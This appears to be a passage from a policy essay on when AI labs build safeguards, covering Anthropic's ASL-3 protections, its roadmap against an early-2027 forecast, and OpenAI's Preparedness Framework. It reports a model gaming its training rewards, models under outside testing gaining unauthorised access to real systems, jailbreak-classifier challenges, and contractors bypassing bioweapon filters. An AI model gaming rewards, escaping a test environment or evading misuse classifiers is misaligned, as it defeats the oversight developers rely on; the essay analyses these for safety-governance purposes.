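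In 2023 Anthropic planned to require ASL-3 safeguards for any model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Thirteen months later it decided that abilities at that level would not require those safeguards. A lab that had built a safeguard solely for self-copying models would have spent its money too soon. The ASL-3 work was still useful because the same protections covered biological weapons.

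Controls can also become obsolete before anyone needs them. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years ago, and he advises people who take later dates seriously to be less keen on approaches tailored to today's world. A classifier trained to recognise today's jailbreaks might need replacing within a few generations of models. Meanwhile, it blocks some harmless requests and occupies engineers who could be fixing present problems. Sarma and colleagues add that a planner can use the risk of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of precaution.

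These objections are strongest when the danger is decades away and the work is specific to one threat. Ord was writing when the median expert in one survey expected human-level AI around 2040. Even then, he thought that long sequences of tasks that each depend on the last, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, were a reason to start sooner. For a lab whose own forecast puts the danger one to three years away, waiting brings little new information and uses up much of the time it has.

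A lab can also start different parts of a safeguard at different times. Shielded buildings and vetted staff can start early because they help against almost any thief and are unlikely to be wasted. Filters for one kind of weapon can wait longer. The SL5 plan by Thiergart and colleagues follows this approach and has a six-month final stage. In the worked example, a lab that had finished its preparations and needed exactly six more months could begin the final stage today and stay within the 10% limit, since 18 − 6 − 12 = 0.

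Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly argues that because short timelines are plausible, safety research needs an "anytime" approach, one that developers could put in place if the capability arrives soon.

### When the start date has passed

Some labs may already be too late for their hardest safeguard. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 will probably not exist before AI crosses the thresholds for automated research if the industry stays on its default path. A lab in this position can still change the safeguard's lead time, the capability's arrival date, the harm caused by being late, or the risk it accepts.

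Moving staff to the safeguard shortens the lead time. In the worked example, a lab that starts today would have to cut the median lead time from 12 months to less than 6 to meet the 10% limit, assuming the uncertainty shrinks in proportion. That might be possible for a classifier if other teams can spare experienced people. It is much less likely for work that has to happen in sequence, where extra people soon slow each other down.

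Delaying training by 7.4 months would push back the arrival date enough to bring the lab in the example within its limit. Alternatively, the lab could train as planned and promise to stop short of the dangerous ability until the safeguard is ready. The safeguard is then never late, provided the lab's tests give enough warning. The calculation gives a lab that starts today a 28% chance of having to stop, and the average stop would last about six and a half months. A finance department could use these figures to decide how much money to hold in reserve. Anthropic's 2023 plan for a pause included keeping existing models available to its partners, so a lab that paused would still have some income.

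OpenAI has stated that safety bars should take priority when meeting them requires slowing the growth of capabilities. But a delay affects only the lab's own models. If a rival reaches the same ability on schedule, the public is exposed to it anyway, and Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This argument is weaker for a lab with a clear lead, because the danger doesn't exist until that lab creates it.

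If a misuse filter is late, limiting the model's release can reduce the harm. In 2023 Anthropic described giving small groups of vetted researchers access to dangerous biological abilities that they might need for cancer research. A limited release can also give defenders time. Lawfare reports that Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used a private version of Anthropic's Mythos to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers could exploit them, and suggests that a few weeks may have been enough. But a few weeks of limited access would do little against a biological threat, because vaccines and stockpiles of equipment take far longer, and even less against theft of the weights.

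Narrowing the requirement makes the safeguard quicker to build. A lab may do this for a good reason, such as learning that an attack it had planned to defend against would add little to the danger, or simply because it is running out of time. One test is whether the lab would have made the same change with two years to spare. Outsiders can judge this only if the lab publishes the old and new requirements, along with evidence about the threat that does not depend on the deadline.

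Finally, a lab can proceed and argue that the risk is acceptable, perhaps because the benefits outweigh the danger or because its model adds little to the risk from rival models. Anthropic's policy sets conditions for relying partly on the second argument when the risk from the whole industry is high. The company has to compare its abilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. But several labs can make this argument about one another at once, and even if each is right that stopping alone would change little, together they would still be running the full risk.

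## A trigger in practice: Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic published a plan to adopt its ASL-3 protections when a trigger was met, and later put working safeguards in place. A large gap was then discovered in them.

| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Specified ASL-3 in its first policy |
| 15 October 2024 | Published the safeguards it planned to build |
| February 2025 | Released Claude Sonnet 3.7, then decided to protect its next top model in advance |
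| 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the security standard |
| Later in May 2025 | Launched Claude Opus 4 and activated the protections |
| April 2026 | Ended an eleven-month gap in the misuse classifiers |
| 14 August 2026 | Disclosed the gap |

In October 2024, Anthropic called its descriptions of the planned safeguards "non-binding" and gave no completion date, so nobody can calculate the planned gap. Outsiders can still estimate the actual gap, but the estimate depends on what counts as finishing the safeguards.

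### Why Anthropic acted without proof

The CBRN-3 threshold concerned a model's ability to help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff compared what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model with what the same attacker could achieve using only the online resources of 2023. They assumed the attacker had money and up to a year to spend, but no specialist knowledge at the start. Anthropic conceded that this comparison was hard to make in practice.

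Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the decision. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold to keep the older protections, but it had improved on some test tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. It decided to put the new protections on its next top model whether or not they proved necessary, so it would be ready in time and could start finding faults early.

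That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tests, such as tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. These results did not prove that it had crossed the threshold. But the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer staff need to determine whether it has crossed it, and they had not finished when the company was ready to launch. The policy required Anthropic to treat the model as dangerous until it could show otherwise, so it activated ASL-3 and continued testing. It said it might return to the older protections if they proved sufficient.

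Later events support this decision. Anthropic's laboratory trial was also inconclusive, so if the company had waited for proof, it might have sold several generations of models without the protections.

Version 2.2 also set out what Anthropic would do if the safeguards were not ready. It could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking answers on the dangerous subject, passing questions about it to a weaker model, or moving the weights to an isolated network. If these were not enough, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic thought it would rarely need the harsher steps. The launch created more immediate pressure, because the company could not release a model that needed the safeguards until the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling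 Officer had approved a report on them.

### What Anthropic built

The standard for misuse required protections "robust to persistent attempts" to abuse the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that there are several reasonable ways to interpret this. The company chose to identify the most likely ways that AI could help someone build a weapon and to put significant obstacles in front of them. It rejected stricter readings that would have required it to guard against unlikely paths too, or to stop every attempt. Anthropic had also written the standard itself, and it was the one that judged that its protections met it.

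The experts Anthropic consulted thought a novice would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. The company therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks and gave less attention to tricks that extract a single fact.

The main obstacle to misuse is a set of classifiers. To train them, staff wrote descriptions of prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and uses that were close to dangerous but might be acceptable. They used these descriptions to generate thousands of artificial conversations of each kind, then trained language models to block the harmful ones.

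 At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also names chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

Anthropic had tested an earlier version of the classifiers in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. That is well above the ten hours Habryka guessed it would take to break any model's limits. But the classifiers that guarded Opus 4 were smaller, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat.

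Other measures deal with what the classifiers miss or wrongly block:

- **Access controls.** Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain classifiers if they have a legitimate need. Staff check each organisation, its security and its record of following the rules.
- **Bug bounty.** Outsiders can earn between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. If one takes 50 hours to find, the top payment works out at $520 an hour.
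- **Rapid response.** Staff can often adjust the classifiers to stop a new jailbreak within one to ten days. A fundamental weakness could take weeks or months to fix.

To prevent theft of the weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company devices run only approved software. At the time, 5.2% of employees worked on security or closely related jobs, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range that Anthropic expected the standard to require.

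Anthropic had not finished some of this work when it activated the protections. It described its caps on outgoing data as "preliminary" and expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights unnoticed. It was also still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls and ways around them. The company predicted that its first implementation would almost certainly be imperfect.

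### The amendment of 14 May 2025

Shortly before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the range of employees its security standard had to stop. The old wording exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard, but version 2.2 exempted all sophisticated insiders and anyone working for a state. Anthropic called this a "minor revision" to a footnote.

Anthropic defined a "sophisticated insider" by access, not skill, as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A basic insider has no such access and cannot request it. The amendment therefore excluded the employees best placed to steal the weights, including a disgruntled engineer with no link to any government.

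Anthropic reasoned that such thefts added little to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. In its main weapons scenario, many people get access to an unguarded model, and the company thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. Few employees could steal the weights, so it judged that they did not change the risk much. The standard also applied to models that could automate an entry-level researcher's work, but there Anthropic worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require stealing weights.

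This argument about likelihood is reasonable, but it leaves out how much harm one theft could do. Anthropic can often patch a jailbreak within days, but it can't recall stolen weights. A single employee who published them would give everyone an unguarded model. In its activation report, Anthropic warned that stolen weights would allow the persistent, unrestricted use central to its weapons scenario. RAND also includes disgruntled employees among the attackers that SL3 should stop.

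Critics also objected to the timing, saying that Anthropic had narrowed a requirement just as it came due. Mowshowitz argues more generally, in his review of the August 2026 Risk Report, that good evidence can justify loosening a rule, but he thinks the evidence should have to be much stronger when a company is responding to a pending event, because people rushing to release a product will find rationalisations.

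One test of the amendment is whether Anthropic would have made it with two years to spare. Anthropic's stated reason would have applied equally well in October 2024, when it last clarified which attackers were in scope, and its changelog cites no new evidence since then. Staff may have noticed that the old wording was too broad when they had to check their controls against it, and they may also have found that they could not meet it in time. The changelog does not list the extra controls that the old wording required or the progress on each, which would help outsiders tell these explanations apart.

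The amendment removed an obligation but left in place the controls Anthropic had already built. For instance, a second person must still approve access, which makes theft harder for an employee acting alone. Anthropic also promised to strengthen its defences against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels. Fifteen months later, sophisticated insiders were still outside the scope of the ASL-3 protections, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

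### Eleven months without classifiers

The August 2026 Risk Report also revealed that the misuse classifiers had never covered some of the people using the models. Anthropic pays outside vendors whose workers talk to its models and rate the answers to help train them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed them, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

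The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the system did not record conversations that the classifiers would have flagged or send them for review. Anthropic's policy allowed weaker safeguards for internal users if access controls and monitoring compensated. Here the vendors vetted the workers, and many vendors had no screening that could have stopped the attackers Anthropic was worried about. The company conceded that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

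After finding the problem, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the workers had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises in which workers tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

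Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The review is good evidence that nobody openly asked for a weapon, but weaker evidence that nobody spread a project over many short conversations. The workers averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so one of them could have done this. Anthropic makes a similar point when it argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days. According to ai.rud.is, the requests involved in developing a biological weapon may look harmful only when viewed together.

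Contractors on the same platforms also exploited a flaw to get a key to other models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview with no biological classifiers blocking its answers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off access within 90 minutes.

When Anthropic published a Risk Report in February 2026, the classifiers were still off for contractors, and it had not considered the platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. It also now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. Mowshowitz agrees this is the right worry. If someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route without classifiers rather than a jailbreak.

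### How late the protections were

The protections have several possible completion dates, and each gives a different actual lag.

| What counts as fully working | Date | Actual lag |
|---|---|---|
| Protections activated for the public launch | May 2025 | None |
| Biological classifiers also running on contractor traffic | April 2026 | About 11 months |
| Data caps low enough to make theft very difficult | Not published | Unknown |
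| Security that meets the standard as worded before 14 May 2025 | Not published | Unknown |

The zero in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because Anthropic announced the activation, the launch and its doubts about the threshold together, and a lab that does this will always appear to be on time. The measure is fair for misuse by the public, since customers could not use Opus 4 until the launch. It is too generous for theft, because the weights could have been stolen while staff were still testing the model. An auditor would need to know when the model first showed the worrying abilities and which security controls were running that day.

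Eleven months is the better figure for the classifiers' delay. Most customers had the protection from the start, but 50,000 people is a large exception for a safeguard against a few determined attackers. Anthropic never published a planned completion date, so it is impossible to tell how much of the delay came from a late plan, an early capability or late work.

The release rule seems to have got the safeguards finished for the product it governed. In seven months, Anthropic went from a non-binding plan to live classifiers and more than 100 new security controls, in time for the first model that might need them. It was ready partly because its decision after Sonnet 3.7 rested on an informal forecast that the next models would be close to the threshold. If it had waited for the Opus 4 results, it would have had to delay the launch or rely on interim measures.

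No launch depended on the contractor platforms, and the fault there lasted until the following April. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to re-approve its safeguards at least once a year, which is too infrequent to catch such a fault quickly. On the day of activation, a lab could send harmless test prompts through every route to the model, using prompts that should trigger the classifiers, and check that each was blocked and logged. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rivals' safeguards have similar gaps.

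## Anthropic's roadmap set beside its forecast

Anthropic never gave a completion date for its ASL-3 protections, but since February 2026 it has published dates for its main safety goals in its roadmap. The roadmap also includes a forecast that automated R&D is plausible "as soon as early 2027". Anthropic's policy defines the automated R&D threshold in nearly the same words as the forecast, so an outsider can calculate the planned gaps between the forecast date and the dates of the safety goals.

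The table uses 1 January 2027 as the forecast date, the strictest reading of "early 2027". Using the end of March instead would lower every planned gap by three months. Negative numbers are months of slack, and "open" means the goal was unfinished when the roadmap was updated on 19 October.

| Goal | Original date | Latest date | Outcome | Planned gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Same | Met | −9 |
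| Report on keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Same | Met on 29 March; no new goal followed | −9 |
| Roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Same | Declared met on 8 July | −6 |
| First phase of a mock secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Mostly met, without the physical security | −3 |
| Prototype check on where outputs come from | 30 September 2026 | Same | Met | −3 |
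| Alignment audits and related measures | 1 October 2026 | Same | Partly met, then retired | −3 |
| Proposal on outside evaluators inside labs | 15 December 2026 | Same | Open | −0.5 |
| Better internal search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Same | Met on 6 October 2026 | 0 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Same | Open | 0 |
| Central records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | Same | Open | 0 |
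| Proposal on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Same | Open | +0.5 |
| Hardening the whole company | 1 July 2027 | Same | Open | +6 |

### No slack in January and a late goal in July

Two safeguards are still due on 1 January, which leaves no slack if the ability arrives on the forecast date. Anthropic probably has more time than that, because early 2027 is its earliest date for the ability, not its central estimate.

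Anthropic could also meet both goals without full coverage. Its system for investigating attacks will at first cover only possible cyberattacks on some of its products. The heading of the goal for central records refers to "moving toward" having "eyes on everything", whereas the roadmap's forecast section refers to "achieving" this.

Anthropic's plan schedules the hardening goal for three to six months after the company expects a model that automates research to be plausible. Hardening is the broad programme of fixes meant to protect the weights and the training process, so it bears directly on whether someone could steal such a model. Anthropic expects to have met "most of the goals listed above" by the time the model is plausible, but hardening is not among the five examples it names. That expectation is therefore consistent with the plan's dates, but Anthropic has not explained what would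 protect the weights in the meantime.

Anthropic had already set the July 2027 date in February, according to Mowshowitz's summary of the first roadmap, which gave it a little over 16 months to finish the hardening. Counted back from the forecast, the same lead time would have required a start in late August 2025 to finish on 1 January, or in November 2025 to finish by the end of March. These dates are approximate, since some of the work was probably under way before the roadmap came out.

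It is unclear whether Anthropic based its goals on its forecast. Mowshowitz thinks it did. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky explains that staff chose goals by asking who would need to be involved and whether those people thought the work was doable. He contrasts this with the old policy, which derived its requirements from what would keep risk low. On his account, the dates reflect how fast Anthropic thinks it can work, and 1 January may simply be the end of a planning year.

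The next table gives the result for four possible arrival dates, if Anthropic finishes both safeguards exactly on schedule.

| Ability arrives | Central records | Hardening |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 5.5 months late | 11.5 months late |
| 1 January 2027 | On time | 6 months late |
| 31 March 2027 | 3 months early | 3 months late |
| 1 July 2027 | 6 months early | On time |

The date in the first row has passed, but METR thinks it could be the right one. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR had access to a private version of the report and to extensive unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

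METR's view concerns the early warning, a dramatic acceleration of progress, which does not require models that could replace Anthropic's researchers. In the same month, METR judged a newer model unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. The hardening may therefore be nearly a year late for the acceleration but still in time for full automation.

### A forecast unchanged since February

Anthropic has not changed the forecast in eight months of updates to the roadmap. The paragraph containing it is identical in the May and October versions, and the date matches the one Mowshowitz reported when the roadmap first appeared. The only change to the accompanying list of expectations is that Anthropic had named its two security research projects by May. The earliest date was ten months away in February and less than four weeks away by early December.

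Keeping a forecast can be the right decision, and the evidence here was mixed. Anthropic's capability index rose sharply with Mythos Preview in April, but its growth had returned to the old rate by September. However, the roadmap contains no sign that anyone reconsidered the date. Its description of current models is still dated 22 February. In February it listed a more dangerous weapons ability that might arrive "in the next few months", and in October that ability is still under the same heading.

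Other parts of that section are out of date. It still describes the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Anthropic's models as very low, but Axios reported that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The October list of expectations also includes the alignment measures from a goal that Anthropic retired in the same update. Outsiders therefore have reason to treat "early 2027" as a forecast made in February, not one Anthropic has confirmed since.

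A dated line such as "reviewed in October, no change" would fix much of this. A central estimate beside the earliest date would be even better, because readers could see whether the two had moved closer together.

### How the goals have gone

Anthropic has met four of the eight goals it set in February and retired one. The other three are still open. It finished the system for finding jailbreaks twelve weeks early, and the system did at least as well as the bug bounty in every comparison. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of success, so it hadn't chosen an easy target to make itself look good.

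Anthropic set out to build a method for classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons, but it reported a comparison only for those that guard against biological weapons. It also judged its own result, although it used a test it had announced in advance.

The alignment goal went less well. It committed Anthropic to four main pieces of work:

- keeping the public version of Claude's constitution, the document describing how its models should behave, in line with the version used in training;
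- checking a representative sample of training data and rewards against the constitution;
- assessing models' behaviour, partly with interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings;
- thoroughly testing its own arguments that its models are aligned.

Anthropic reported in October that it had kept the constitution up to date and included interpretability evidence in all recent system cards. It had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it intended. It had stopped the routine checks of training data because they had found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It retired the goal eighteen days after the deadline, while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective.

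Stopping a check that finds nothing is a sensible use of staff, and Anthropic repeated the check once more before reporting and again found nothing. But the company has not replaced it with another dated goal, so alignment is now the only one of the roadmap's four main areas without one, just as the earliest forecast date approaches. Anthropic promises only to keep publishing the constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version.

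The data retention goal left outsiders even less to follow. Anthropic finished an internal report three days early and promised to announce by 11 May whether it would set a new goal. On 5 May it announced that it would not, because it had started a major project to improve how it keeps data for certain future models and thought its internal processes would put enough pressure on staff without a public date. Anthropic kept its promise, but the safeguard that the report was meant to lead to has no published deadline.

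One of Anthropic's new policy goals is to publish, by 15 January, either a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to publish one. Since either document meets the goal, Anthropic can hardly miss it. The deadline can make the company reach a decision, but outsiders will learn little about progress from seeing it met.

Anthropic has done best on goals that required a document or a prototype. The goals still open require changes to systems across the company, the kind of work for which Karnofsky thinks public goals are effective. The January deadlines will therefore be a better test of the roadmap than anything so far.

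### The security Anthropic recommends but does not promise

The roadmap covers what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) pairs those plans with what the company thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep risk low.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry | Does Anthropic expect to meet it? |
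|---|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Stop misuse and theft by individuals and small teams | Yes |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Extend ASL-3 to more uses | Stop well-resourced attackers; roughly SL4 | Not stated |
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Report on abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Show that models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage | Yes |
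| Automated R&D | Security research, central records, alignment assessments, jailbreak searches and reports | Stop attackers backed by top-tier states; roughly SL4 | Not stated |

Mowshowitz draws attention to the last column. Anthropic states for some thresholds that it expects to meet the recommendation, and he infers that it does not expect to meet it for the others. For automated R&D, Anthropic writes only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, and that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

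The difference is especially large for insiders. Anthropic recommends that, at this threshold, even malicious employees with the greatest possible access, including the chief executive, should gain no significant help towards causing a catastrophe. Its ASL-3 security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders. The central records would help to catch them, but Anthropic would still need strong limits on what each person can do.

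Even SL4 may be too low. A model that could automate weapons research would be an obvious target for the top-priority state operations that only SL5 is meant to stop, and Thiergart and colleagues propose SL5 for companies at this stage. Anthropic leaves some room for a higher level because it would base its security on the strongest plausible attackers. It would not count countries and companies that had joined a credible safety regime among those attackers, so an international agreement could reduce the security each lab needs.

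Anthropic has no date for reaching SL4, so the planned gap for its own recommendation is undefined. It attributes the lack of a commitment to a collective action problem, in which companies acting separately get a worse result than they could together. The public faces the combined risk from every developer. If one company paused development to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advanced, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

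Two staff at GovAI accept that the problem is real. They point out that Anthropic used to start with strong requirements it could lower if competitors were careless, whereas under the new policy it starts with weaker ones it will raise if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign hard for regulation, and in March they thought Anthropic was not doing enough by that standard.

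In August, Anthropic also called for a verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace "as soon as possible". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A 90-day wait would cover about half of the six-month gap in the hardening plan.

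Some critics reject the reason itself. Mowshowitz argues that if the recommendations are what safety requires, then anything less is by definition not enough. He cites the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who thinks that if Anthropic fails to match them, at least while it is ahead, voluntary self-governance will have failed. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Anthropic treats political will as outside its control, when it could help create that will by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable.

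Karnofsky replies that some companies not far behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning. He also doubts that stopping alone would alarm anyone, because the evidence of danger is likely to stay ambiguous for a long time.

The collective action argument is stronger for slowing down than for security. A lab that secures its weights gets much of the benefit whatever its rivals do, because it protects its own work from theft. But if several labs have equally capable models, a spy can target the one with the weakest security, and the public gains little from what the others spend. The case for leaving SL4 as a recommendation is therefore reasonable when Anthropic is level with its rivals but weak when it is ahead.

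Mowshowitz separately objects to the whole row for automated R&D. He thinks the main danger of automated research is that AI abilities grow too fast for anyone to keep control. Guarding weights and catching misuse are worthwhile, but they would not prepare a lab for that. Anthropic's proposal on pace, due in January, is the only roadmap goal aimed directly at this problem, and it is a proposal for governments, not a limit on the company.

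### When Anthropic would delay

Anthropic's policy includes three commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two apply only to models that have crossed the automated R&D threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
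| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safeguards | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

No commitment covers a close competitor with weaker safeguards, which Mowshowitz considers the most likely case. The standards of proof also favour going ahead, because the first commitment does not apply if Anthropic is unsure whether it leads, and the second does not apply if even one competitor is careless. In November OpenAI's best public model roughly tied with Anthropic's on the Epoch index, so Anthropic would struggle to show a clear lead unless its unreleased models are far ahead.

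The delay under the first commitment would probably be too short to reach SL4. It ends when Anthropic has its strong argument or loses its lead, whichever comes first. If Anthropic crossed the threshold with a five-month lead and needed two years to reach SL4, it would delay for at most five months and could then proceed with 19 months of security work left. The commitment is useful for safeguards that take a few months, such as classifiers, but much less useful for secure buildings.

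Anthropic can do more than its policy requires. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, and the current policy adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments do not cover. Also in April, it made its largest known diversion of staff to security, which none of the three commitments required.

### The April 2026 security effort

In early April, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes the company-wide effort that the team then directed. This effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product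 teams stopped developing most new features.

Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers stayed for two to three months, they put in 25 to 38 years of work between them. Among other changes, Anthropic:

- reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding weights or customer data;
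- set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless someone had allowed it;
- required internal services to prove their identity to each other;
- retired old infrastructure and shared services.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the effort. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older methods of access control and monitoring could not handle. And the company was adding infrastructure so quickly that security had to grow with it. Anthropic wrote that the team had seen "where agentic AI use was heading", so it was partly looking ahead. But the model and the agents already existed, and Anthropic did not cite the early-2027 forecast as a reason.

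The order of events also suggests that Anthropic was reacting. It was already training Mythos Preview in February, when it undid three days of training after finding that the model had learned to game its rewards. On 19 February it set the hardening goal for July 2027. About six weeks later it began moving engineers, and in May it took resources from the study of isolated networks to speed up the hardening. If the forecast had driven the schedule, the surge would more likely have come before Anthropic trained a model that spies would want. Instead, Anthropic had that model for several months before most teams finished their work.

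Anthropic still made a substantial sacrifice for security, though no rule required it. This supports Karnofsky's claim that the company can make such choices without the threat of a pause, although the security team's alarm seems to have mattered more than the public goal. It also suggests that GovAI's proposal for minimum staffing commitments is practical, since Anthropic found 150 engineers at short notice.

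The published dates don't show how much the surge achieved. Anthropic did not bring forward the July 2027 deadline, and in October it widened the goal. Much of the original list may be finished well before July. If Anthropic published the percentage of the work it had finished every few months, outsiders would know how much protection the weights will have in January.

Anthropic again acted once an existing process was under strain, this time the vetting of tasks used for reinforcement learning. Staff were creating tasks faster than they could vet them, and some had flaws that rewarded cheating. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as cheating, broken instructions or faulty settings, and restored the flagged tasks only after fixing them.

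The April work largely did not cover the tests that outside organisations run on Anthropic's models. On 30 July the company disclosed three incidents in which models under test had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside evaluator's test environment was mistakenly left open to the internet, and Anthropic had relied mainly on that environment's isolation to contain the models. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and within about a month it had built a classifier that could block an escape attempt and alert a person. The short build time shows that Anthropic could have had this safeguard before the incidents if it had identified the need.

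By November Anthropic had delayed a model's release by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. This is the closest Anthropic has come to making a release depend on a dated safeguard since it dropped its old commitment to pause. But the January deadline is for progress in general, and Amodei judges whether that progress is enough. Delaying a release also does little to prevent theft if the weights already exist, and six weeks is only a quarter of the time between 1 January and the hardening deadline.

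## OpenAI's warnings and safeguards, from biology to cyberattack

OpenAI's policy sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model with High capability needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In August 2026 OpenAI found that it might have its first Critical model, Astra, but it had not yet published the safeguards such a model would need.

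### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers three kinds of ability that could cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Help people with basic training make known weapons | Help experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or engineer a biological threat without human help |
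| Cyberattack | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automate AI research, or sustain progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

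OpenAI also requires a High standard of security in all three categories, and this applies during development. If a model is rated High for cyberattack, OpenAI needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it internally on a large scale.

In every category, OpenAI will halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. It had not written that standard as of April 2025, but said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

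The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the panel, though the board can reverse the decision. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a clause about competitors with weaker safeguards. OpenAI may lower its own safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but it has to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

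### From forecasts to triggers

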